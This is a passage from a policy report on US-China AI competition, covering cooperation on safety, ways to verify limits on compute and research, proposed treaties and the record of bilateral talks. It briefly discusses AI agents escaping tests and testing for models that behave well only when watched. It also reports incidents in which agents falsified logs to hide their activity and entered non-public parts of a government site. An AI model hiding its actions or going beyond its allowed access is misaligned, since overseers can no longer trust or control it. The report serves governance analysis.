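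That same day, however, the foreign ministry rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. In a briefing reported in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance, and called for "open and inclusive" development of AI. China's AI industry leaders have generally not asked for a slowdown either, according to Mint.

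Beijing therefore accepts much of the warnings about AI but rejects the proposed response, which is a consistent position. Rapley thinks China is not close to the self-improving AI that worries Amodei, so its government can reasonably reply that the Americans should slow their own laboratories if they find the work there frightening. This reply would be less reasonable if Chinese laboratories caught up.

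### What regulators and laboratories do

China regulates AI more than the United States does, though mostly for reasons other than fear of superintelligence. Since August 2023, companies have had to assess and register many generative AI services before offering them to the public. The official assessment standard lists 31 risks, nearly all of them about what a model might write, such as statements that violate "core socialist values". These rules show that Beijing is willing to delay a product for political reasons. Officials could use the same powers to delay a model that might escape control, but the rules aren't evidence that they would.

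The safety framework does cover loss of control. Its first version appeared in 2024, and the third, in September 2026, deals with autonomous agents, cyberattacks by powerful models and self-improvement. The framework describes the risks and suggests responses, but companies can ignore its suggestions more easily than a registration rule. A 2024 resolution by the Communist Party's leadership also called for an oversight system for AI safety.

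China also has a safety research community. In February 2025, during an international summit in Paris, Chinese policy experts and scientists launched the China AI Safety and Development Association with government support. It is a network of existing institutions that serves as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Triolo, who attended a closed meeting where the network was presented, describes its work on testing models and reducing fraud as advanced. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment calls the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, another centre of safety research, "highly reputable". In 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of frontier models that sets thresholds beyond which developers should stop or add safeguards.

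Yi Zeng, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, has written that the danger of human extinction is "growing by the day". Chinese scientists share some of the worst fears of their American colleagues and can say so in public. It is harder to tell how much influence they have over China's AI companies.

The companies themselves have a weaker record. Triolo notes that some Chinese models lacked the safeguards against chemical, biological and nuclear misuse that companies such as Anthropic emphasise. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute gave both DeepSeek and Zhipu AI an F for safety, while the best American company, Anthropic, got a C+. The institute graded mainly on what companies disclosed and acknowledged that Chinese firms regulate themselves differently, so the grades may make their practices look worse than they are. The grades are still a reason to doubt that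 Chinese companies are as careful as their government's speeches suggest.

### Why each side distrusts the other's proposals

Beijing has good reason to think that a slowdown would preserve the American lead. If both countries stopped tomorrow, the United States would have better models than China and roughly sixteen times as much training compute. If the agreement later collapsed, the United States would resume development from ahead. China would concede even more under Amodei's version of a slowdown, because American companies would slow only as far as their lead allowed while export controls held China back.

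The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, as saying that China regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability" and is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. The state-owned China Daily compared Amodei's plan to a club whose members write the rules before announcing the guest list. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told NPR that the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to compute.

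China has objected to a freeze of this kind before. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, under water and in space. China, which had not yet built a bomb, denounced the treaty as a fraud meant to protect their monopoly, and carried out its first test the next year. It signed a complete ban on testing in 1996, less than two months after its last test. This suggests that China may refuse limits while it is behind and accept them once it feels secure, which would make an early AI agreement less likely.

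The accusation is also convenient for Beijing, because as long as officials can dismiss a slowdown as containment, they needn't say which limits they would accept on fair terms. Some Chinese commentators do accept that the danger is shared. Chen's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026), in the Global Times, has the subheading "A 'winner' cannot escape safety risks", which is close to the argument of American critics of the race.

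Washington also has reasons to be suspicious. Chinese calls for cooperation on safety usually come with complaints about chip controls, as Xi's did in July. The Fudan article calls chips the most practical and "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in talks about AI. An American official could easily conclude that China wants computing power in return for talking. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said in May that it would be "dumb" to sell advanced technology to a country that could copy it and "leapfrog it".

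Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more cynical explanation that month, saying that China was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was in the lead. On this view, China would drop the rules if it pulled ahead. American officials also remember that in 2015 Xi said China had no intention of militarising the disputed Spratly Islands, where it later installed missiles.

Each government could be right about the other's motives and still be wrong about the danger. Amodei can sincerely fear a runaway AI and also want American companies to win, just as Xi can fear one and also want more Nvidia chips. Looking at what each side would give up under its own proposal is more useful than judging its motives. Beijing has little reason to trust a plan that restricts only China, and Washington has little reason to trust one that begins with the delivery of chips and requires China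 to give up nothing.

### How to tell if China starts to race

On the evidence up to December 2026, China is competing hard in AI but has not put superintelligence ahead of its other goals. Some of its companies would like to build superintelligence, and the state could do more than it does now to speed them up. The signs in the table would help show which way China is moving.

| Where to look | Sign that China had started to race | Sign that it had declined to race |
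|---|---|---|
| State plans | A target date or a special budget for AGI or superintelligence | New targets that mainly concern adoption |
| Chips | The state moves most advanced chips to one or two laboratories, or buys foreign chips on almost any terms | Chips stay spread across many companies and uses |
| Openness | Leading laboratories stop publishing their models and research on government orders | Leading laboratories keep publishing them |
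| Safety rules | Regulators exempt the leading laboratories from reviews | Regulators hold back a powerful Chinese model because it is dangerous |
| Response to an American slowdown | The state gives its laboratories more money and chips so that they can overtake | The state limits its own laboratories, or leaves their resources unchanged |

Some of these signs are ambiguous. In 2025 Chinese authorities advised AI leaders not to travel to the United States, which might suggest a secret project but might also reflect fear that the Americans would detain them or learn commercial secrets. A company may stop publishing its models because it wants to charge for them. The movement of chips is a less ambiguous sign, because China has few to spare and factories and hospitals can't use the ones that go to a superintelligence project.

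A Chinese decision to hold back a powerful model that was dangerous for non-political reasons would be the strongest evidence of restraint. Holding it back would cost a Chinese company money and give its American competitors an advantage.

The argument that China will race regardless depends mostly on how China would respond to an American slowdown, which nobody can observe until the United States slows down. A short delay would test this with fairly little risk to the American lead. If American laboratories waited the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests before using a new model to build the next, they would probably still be ahead afterward, and intelligence agencies could watch what China did in the meantime. The agencies would have to track budgets and chips rather than the quality of Chinese models, because the models would probably improve more slowly with less to copy, even if Beijing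 were trying as hard as it could to catch up.

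## Forms of collaboration and how they could be verified

Washington and Beijing could work together on AI without first settling whether China is racing. Some forms of collaboration help a country even if its rival does nothing in return. If American laboratories learn a better way to test whether a model can help design a pathogen, Americans are safer whatever Chinese laboratories do. Other forms, such as a joint slowdown, help only if the other side complies, so each government would need a way to verify that it does. The table starts with the proposals that require the least from the two governments.

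| Form | What each side gains | What it could leak | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Less chance of mistaking an accident for an attack | Weak points in its own systems | Overlapping interests |
| Exchange of testing methods | Better tests, and a sense of how well the other side understands a danger | Hints about how to build a dangerous ability | Overlapping interests |
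| Keeping dangerous models from terrorists and criminals | Fewer attacks by groups that neither side can deter | Details of laboratory security | Overlapping interests, except over open models |
| Joint safety research | Faster progress on controlling AI | Methods that also make AI more capable | Overlapping interests and a careful choice of topics |
| Shared red lines | A more predictable rival in a crisis | Little from a declaration, military secrets from an inspection | Overlapping interests for some lines, verification for others |
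| Coordinated pacing | More time for safety work without falling behind | Where its chips are and what they do | Verification |
| Verified moratorium | No superintelligence on either side while it lasts | The above, plus the work of its researchers | Very intrusive verification |

Interests overlap in this sense when each government would have reason to keep its side of an arrangement even if it assumed the worst about the other.

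### Warnings, tests and dangerous models

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a Chinese laboratory and breaks into an American electricity company. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that governments may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack as AI systems become more autonomous. The Chinese government could call to explain what had happened and tell American engineers how to block the agent. The call would reveal that a Chinese laboratory had lost control of a system, but the government might prefer that to being blamed for an attack.

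A government could pass off a deliberate attack as an accident. Washington would therefore give more weight to a warning that came before anyone had noticed the intrusion and included details that helped stop it. An attacker would rarely want to reveal such details.

Exchanging testing methods requires a little more from each side. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) compares such tests to crash tests for cars. It suggests starting with how to organise red teams, groups of testers who try to make a model misbehave. Each side would keep some information to itself, including the prompts it uses to extract sensitive data from models and any specialist biological knowledge that could raise the danger.

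Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, calls this general approach "AI safety in parallel". Each country would make its own systems safer for its own reasons, and experts would compare notes. Sheehan argues that this doesn't require trust. Americans needn't believe Chinese officials who say they take a danger very seriously, because the officials' answers to technical questions will often show whether they have thought hard about it. Those answers are evidence of the officials' understanding, but not of their intentions.

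Testing for a dangerous ability can come close to building it. Sheehan's rule is to compare how much a technique improves safety with how much it improves capability. By this rule, a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would be worth giving even to an adversary. Nobody can measure either effect that precisely in advance, but the rule is enough to decide the easy cases. A method for catching models that behave well only during tests mostly improves safety, while a set of difficult biology problems can also be used as training material.

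*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), published by the Brookings Institution, proposes a similar design. Technical experts from both countries would meet regularly to discuss a short list of risks, such as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. The talks would exclude export controls and Chinese access to American models, and neither side would adopt a safety measure in exchange for a concession. The paper cites as precedent the 2024 statement in which Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Each already had its own reasons for that policy, and the two governments negotiated only over the announcement.

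An arrangement like this involves no promises, so nobody can cheat on it. But without promises it can do little about a race, because a laboratory could skip even a better test to save time. Sheehan accepts that the parallel approach may not be enough.

Singer and Sheehan both reject "chips for safety", a trade in which the United States would loosen export controls in return for Chinese safety measures. Sheehan thinks a government that took precautions only as a concession would take them half-heartedly. This is a good argument about safety research, which requires initiative, but it is weaker for anything an inspector can count, because a country can keep to a limit on chips even if it does so grudgingly.

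The two governments could also help each other keep dangerous models from terrorists and criminals. After the May summit, Scott Bessent said they would set up a protocol on best practices for this. They could compare ways of screening customers, spotting suspicious requests and preventing model theft. General advice would be safer to share than the details of any laboratory's defences, which would be useful to the other side's spies.

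Open models are especially hard to address because anyone can download one and remove its safeguards. Almost all of China's models are open, and MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see pressure to restrict them as an attempt to hold back its industry. They propose joint work on making open models more secure, which is an unsolved problem. Until somebody solves it, an agreement that excluded open models would do little to stop a criminal who could download a dangerous one. China has its own reasons to care, since criminals can use a Chinese model against Chinese banks.

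### Joint research and shared red lines

Safety research can make AI more powerful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training favours the ones they prefer, grew partly out of work on making AI follow human wishes. It also turned awkward text predictors into popular assistants such as ChatGPT. A joint project on making AI follow instructions could help a Chinese laboratory improve its products or the Chinese army improve its weapons.

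Researchers already publish much of their safety work, so doing it jointly would give away little extra. The bigger loss would probably be unwritten know-how, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run from crashing. The two countries could limit that loss by studying older models, keeping the staff of frontier projects out of the joint laboratory, and choosing topics such as containing an agent or detecting deception. Knowledge would also come in from China, where Sheehan thinks future breakthroughs in testing and safety may well happen.

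Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) find in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states can already verify agreements to pool resources, because a joint institution normally shows its members how it spends them. They are less hopeful about one state handing knowledge to another, because the recipient can't easily prove that it won't misuse the knowledge. A joint laboratory on neutral ground is therefore easier to justify than a transfer of methods between national laboratories, though its researchers would still take home what they learned.

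Shared red lines are actions that both governments declare off limits. Paul Triolo, quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, suggests red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by non-state groups. Self-interest supports some of these much better than others. Neither president wants a computer to start a nuclear war, so each would probably keep people in charge without a treaty. China gains a lot from copying American models and would not stop because of a declaration. A red line on cyberattacks would also be hard to police, because states can develop cyberweapons in secret and often can't tell who has attacked them, as Harack and colleagues note.

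Sun Chenghao, one of the Tsinghua essayists, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He proposes that experts break decisions about nuclear weapons into steps, identify the risks at each one and look for limits both sides could accept. He also wants Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle of human control.

In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) propose combining such guardrails with vigorous competition. They think export controls can delay powerful Chinese AI but not prevent it. They also want Washington to assure Beijing that it does not intend to undermine the Communist Party's authority, because frightened Chinese leaders might cut corners on safety or put the country's resources behind a single national champion. Washington could show good faith by paying to fix flaws in open-source software that both countries use.

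The two countries would also need to verify their commitments, probably by tracking computing power. Brundage and Werner point to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. The reassurance would disappoint some Americans, who would like AI to help Chinese citizens escape censorship, and it would be only a promise. The software repairs are more convincing because Chinese engineers could check them, but checking them would not show what the American military plans to do.

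### Plans for slowing down together

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked Washington to prepare for a slowdown, without asking for one yet. Their letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, launched with 1,134 signatures, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* later put the count at 1,224. The signatories ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that Sam Altman has talked with the White House about building such tools.

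Fortune (2026) called the letter careful and slightly vague. The letter does not specify what would trigger a slowdown, who would decide or what China would have to do. But its request makes sense even for people who disagree about those questions, because a president who wanted a deal in a crisis could not install monitoring equipment in Chinese data centres within a few weeks. Developing the equipment now would not commit the United States to using it or reveal secrets about American models.

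The philosopher William MacAskill proposes a conditional pause in *A Global Convention to Govern the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which the research organisation Forethought published as work in progress. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for one month when AI progress was about to accelerate sharply. A panel of experts would decide when to start the pause, guided by technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic data. During the pause, the United States would host a convention to draft treaties on further AI development, new weapons, resources in space and the protection of democracy. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too and did not steal models. The United States would probably still have the final say, much as it did over the United Nations Charter.

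A country that is half a year ahead can pause for a month and stay ahead, even if China ignores the invitation. MacAskill concedes that the plan might fail if the lead shrank to a few months, and that a convention would come too late if AI accelerated within days. Governments could verify the pause only if they had installed the monitoring beforehand, so MacAskill's convention depends on the tools that the letter requests.

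The most detailed plan comes from a forecasting group and takes the form of a story. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also known as Plan A, is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains the steps:

1. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make.
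2. They locate existing chips from sales records and by looking for large data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5%.
3. They move the chips to licensed data centres called whitesites, where each side's auditors can check the monitoring equipment.
4. They set the same ceiling on AI capability for both countries and raise it together.

Companies continue to build and sell AI below the ceiling. In the mid-2030s, the governments hold the ceiling at about the level of the most brilliant people. They use AI systems at that level to work on alignment, inside data centres designed to stop the systems from escaping. The plan does not aim for the longest possible delay, because arms control agreements often collapse after a decade or two.

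China would gain a great deal from equal ceilings because it is behind. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, sees this as the plan's main problem, because the concessions that would attract Beijing are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. A deal that kept a decisive American lead, however, would look to Beijing like containment.

Unequal limits are one possible compromise. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan accepted three tons of large warships for every five that Britain and the United States could each have. The United States and China might similarly agree on one ceiling for AI capability but allow the United States more chips, and so a bigger AI industry. Japan came to resent its ratio, though, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

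### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) proposes a moratorium that could last for decades. Its draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. An executive council, at first consisting only of the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could change the limits. People could keep using existing AI.

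The ban would be strict enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better algorithms produce more capable models from the same amount of training. For that reason, the treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating easier, such as work on training one model across many scattered sites.

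The treaty would free each government from two dangers, its rival's dominance and its own loss of control over AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge its drawbacks. The United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, industry and financial markets would suffer, and the treaty would create some opportunities for authoritarian rule. It would also have to be global, because they expect that others would otherwise catch up with the two leaders in a couple of years. Members would pressure countries that stayed out, first with sanctions and then, if necessary, by disrupting their AI projects. Scher and colleagues think a 10% chance of extinction justifies all this, but they admit that the political will does not exist, so their plan includes a version that governments could adopt in stages.

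### Why states rarely accept inspections

Verifying that a rival is complying usually requires inspecting its facilities, and what inspectors see there might help their own country win a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. An inspection must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers that state. If no inspection can do both, the two sides will not reach an agreement.

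In their model, a state can secretly invest in weapons at a cost *k*. In each period the attempt succeeds with probability *λ*, and success is worth *G* more to the state than a collapse of the agreement. If the attempt fails, the other side detects it with probability *τ*. The agreement saves both sides the cost of conflict, which creates a surplus *S* that can reward compliance. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, the state can be induced to comply if

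(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose *λ* is 0.1, *G* is 50, *k* is 1 and *S* is 10. The other side must then detect at least a third of failed attempts. If its spies would detect only 20%, it needs inspections. Raising the figure to 60% would be enough, unless the inspections also revealed so much that the inspecting country could fight a war with smaller losses. That would shrink the surplus, *S*, and if *S* fell to 5, detecting 60% would be too little.

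Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in several historical negotiations. The naval treaties between the world wars needed no inspectors, because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship for years. Limits on air forces would have required inspections, since a factory could switch from airliners to bombers. Britain refused to allow them, partly because inspectors would have seen how few military supplies it had. Saddam Hussein obstructed inspections of his palaces because the United States was trying to overthrow him, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons.

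The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how clever design can help verification. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory, and the final treaty relied on more limited ones. At one missile factory, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the site was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

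AI resembles both the battleships and the aircraft. A giant data centre takes a long time to build and is visible from space. But its chips can be used to answer customers' questions one day and train a forbidden model the next, and satellites can't detect the change. Governments could partly verify a limit on the size of data centres with the methods they already use to spy on each other. To verify a limit on training, they would need an equivalent of the missile sensor.

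### What inspectors could check

Chips are the easiest part of AI to count. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, that only three firms make high-bandwidth memory and that one Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines. Inspectors at those few factories could record each new chip and follow it to a licensed data centre, but Chinese factories would have to admit them too.

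Governments could then check that the chips stayed where they were supposed to be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes one method that uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a message and times the reply. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 300 kilometres away, because no signal could have covered a longer round trip in that time. The method is not invasive, but it can't show what a chip is doing. American officials could test it on exported chips before any treaty existed.

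Large data centres are also fairly easy to find. A site with the computing power of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searched satellite images and found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample. Electricity records could confirm that a site in the images is a data centre, although cryptocurrency mines and some factories use power in a similar way.

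Checking training runs is much harder. Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but that five years of serious effort could make it possible. They assume pessimistic conditions, including fast progress in algorithms and efficient training across many small sites. Even after that effort, they expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons.

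Their method relies on cryptographic commitments, which work like fingerprints for data. A computer turns a file into a short string of characters. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the string, but any change to the file would produce a different one. Applied to a Chinese data centre, the process would go roughly like this:

1. Equipment at the data centre records fingerprints of the code and data that its chips use.
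2. China sends the actual code and data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both countries helped to build and guard.
3. Computers there check that the files match the fingerprints, so China can't substitute harmless ones.
4. They run agreed tests, for example to see whether the work was a forbidden training run.
5. They report only whether China complied, and the United States never sees the files.

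American data centres would go through the same process. The computers would need to check only a sample of the work. If they examined a random 1% of it, and a forbidden training run consisted of 500 pieces that would each reveal the run, the chance of catching at least one would be more than 99%.

The recording equipment could be on the AI chips or elsewhere in the data centre. Some chips already have suitable security features, but new ones would take years to spread, and China might suspect that an American chip contained a back door. Separate devices on the network could use older, simpler parts that both countries could inspect. Harack and colleagues think a few months of focused effort might be enough to design and build some of these devices, though much about using them on a large scale is still unknown. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026)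 develops this approach by monitoring the link between a data centre's clusters and the outside world, instead of each chip.

The neutral data centre would be a prime target for spies because both countries' most valuable secrets would pass through it. Harack and colleagues make first-rate security a condition of the scheme. Neither government should be expected to send its best models there until engineers have built such a site and skilled hackers have tried to break into it.

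### What inspectors could miss

All these checks apply only to chips that inspectors know about. A site of 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment like that on hospitals and supermarkets, and one of 100 fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection gets much harder below about 10,000 H100s, and that a government might succeed in hiding a site of 10,000 to 100,000. The 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis of public images, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

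Whether a hidden site matters depends on the treaty's limit. The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach the limits in various proposals if each chip ran at 40% of an H100's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic.

| Limit on training | 100 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (MIRI) | 10 months | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 8 years | 1 month | 3 days |
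| 10^27 FLOP | 800 years | 8 years | 10 months |

A secret project could break MIRI's limit in less than a year with a shipping container of chips. It would need a site larger than Huawei's at Horinger to break a limit of 10^27 operations in the same time. A higher limit is much easier to verify but allows much more dangerous AI.

Better algorithms make limits on computing power harder to verify. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips now would need only 1,000 in a little over four years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and eventually it would cover sites too small for anyone to find.

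MIRI proposes restricting frontier AI research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) explains that this is difficult because researchers used less computing power than eight H100s provide to develop about half of the innovations behind two leading models, and inspectors could not find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need a bigger test. Scher also estimates that only tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills.

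Scher lists 28 ways of checking on research. Governments could offer informers money and asylum for their families, interview scientists, station auditors inside AI companies and have AI read the companies' code for forbidden work. Some of these methods have precedents. American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher guesses that a ban would cut research effort to 1–10% of its earlier level, mostly because people obey laws and investors avoid illegal projects. But if AI takes over the research, the number of skilled people will matter much less, because a secret project could make copies of an AI that does research.

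Critics of Plan A called its chip tracking a "global panopticon", according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. The charge seems exaggerated as a description of tracking chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars and sit in industrial buildings. It is fairer when applied to restrictions on research, which would mean watching what scientists write and whom they meet. It would also be fairer for chips if the limits fell far enough to cover home computers.

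### Cheating and unequal openness

Verification can miss some hidden chips as long as they can't change the outcome before the other side finds out. The AI Futures Project calculates that a country which hid 1.5% of its chips would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The Institute for Progress attributes 4.6 million H100-equivalents to China, and 1.5% of those would be about 69,000, nearly as many as at Horinger. A cluster that size could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about fourteen months. The estimate of more than a decade therefore assumes that an intelligence explosion needs far more than one such run, and better algorithms could make that assumption wrong.

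The figure of 98.5% may also be optimistic. Public sources identify the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten think more work would reduce the number unaccounted for to about a million, or 5%. Two governments could account for more by opening their companies' sales records, especially if they began soon, while the stock of chips was still fairly small.

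A country could also cheat openly by expelling the inspectors and restarting its data centres. The other side would know at once and could restart its own. Since the United States would restart with far more chips than China, China might ask for a smaller gap before it signed.

Many Americans fear that a treaty would bind only the United States, because it is the more open society. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly built up an enormous germ-weapons programme. American journalists, courts and employees would probably expose a violation by their own government, whereas a Chinese whistleblower might go to prison. This objection is strong against a treaty that relies on promises, as the biological convention did, but weaker against one with inspections, because the United States would learn more from inspecting a closed country than China would from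 inspecting an open one. That also gives Beijing a reason to refuse inspections, as Moscow did for decades.

Beijing can answer that democracies go back on their commitments. The United States left the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had found that Iran was complying. An agreement carried out in small steps, with each side making concessions only as the other did, would limit what either could lose if the other withdrew.

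Incident warnings and careful exchanges of testing methods withstand all these objections because they don't require either government to rely on the other's restraint. Joint research also withstands them if it avoids methods that mainly add capability, as do red lines that each government would keep to anyway. Coordinated pacing could work for some years if it set limits that only large sites could break, but it needs monitoring equipment that nobody has yet installed. The two governments would accept a moratorium as strict as MIRI's only if they feared superintelligence far more than they do now, because it would depend on policing research, which inspectors are least able to do.

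## What US-China talks on AI have achieved and could achieve

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to keep people in charge of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They have not agreed to limit how powerful AI becomes or how fast companies develop it. Between November 2023 and November 2026 they discussed AI at six important meetings, in Woodside, Geneva, Lima, Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. The table compares what each side said after five of them.

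| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Government talks should address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety | The two governments will set up a dialogue on AI |
| Geneva, May 2024 | American officials raised the misuse of AI, including by China | Chinese officials objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry |
| Lima, November 2024 | People must control any decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
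| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on "super intelligence", to meet next by November, and a channel for incidents | A dialogue on AI, to meet next in November, and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | People must be involved in any major military operation, and the two countries will set up "joint guardrails" | The two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control |

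### From Woodside to Lima

The idea of an emergency line for AI dates from Joe Biden's meeting with Xi Jinping in Woodside, California, in 2023. Xi and his foreign minister seemed to seriously want one, according to the Los Angeles Times. They approved talks between officials, which began in Geneva six months later and went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Beijing naturally sees any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". Chinese officials had some reason for suspicion, because the United States had cut China off from the best AI chips in 2022 and tightened the rules a year later.

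Biden and Xi achieved more in Lima, on a much narrower subject. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* describes their statement as the first of its kind between the two countries on nuclear arms and AI, and reports that China's official summary echoed the American one. Their statement is still the clearest limit on a use of AI that both governments have put in writing, but it doesn't rule out much. Under it, a computer could still identify an incoming missile, recommend a launch and choose the targets, as long as a person made the final decision. The two presidents announced no way to verify that a person would make it.

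### Why Washington changed its mind

Sullivan advised Trump's incoming team to continue the talks, but he says they favoured a more laissez-faire approach and showed little interest. Their attitude changed after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model was so good at breaking into computer systems that the company gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Mythos in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about reviving the emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May.

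Mythos gave the two governments a more concrete topic than the runaway AI discussed at the Geneva talks. Chinese laboratories were only months behind, so Washington had to expect that China would soon have a similar model, and that criminals might get one too if a Chinese company released its model openly. Beijing had to accept that an American company already had one. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, said many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair".

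Mythos probably wasn't the only reason. Trump and Xi were already planning several meetings about trade, so they had an occasion to discuss AI and wanted something to announce. Accidents then kept attention on AI. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that nearly 700 OpenAI agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs in the Hugging Face incident in July. Another OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of an Australian government health site.

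Washington's change of mind was also limited. Officials had become willing to talk about accidents, but most still wanted to race. In May Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, saw "almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they believed the winner of the race would take everything.

### The agreement in Washington

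After the Beijing summit in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the planned protocol on keeping powerful models from terrorists and criminals. The two governments took another four months to agree on the incident channel, which they worked out through their trade negotiators, whereas diplomats and national security officials had run the Geneva talks. Shortly before Xi's visit, Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led talks on AI in the United States as part of the eighth round of trade consultations. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

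The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Bessent said the negotiators had also discussed uncontrolled behavior by AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال* (2026).

Trump and Xi approved the results a few days later. The White House announced them in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both versions, which are almost identical apart from the name of the technology. Both describe a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral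 communication channel" for incidents. Neither mentions limits on AI or defines an incident. Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) reports that, according to China's account of the talks, Xi told Trump the two sides could jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote soon afterwards that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". He was objecting to international bodies, which doesn't rule out a bargain between two governments, but his objection shows how suspicious the administration is of binding rules.

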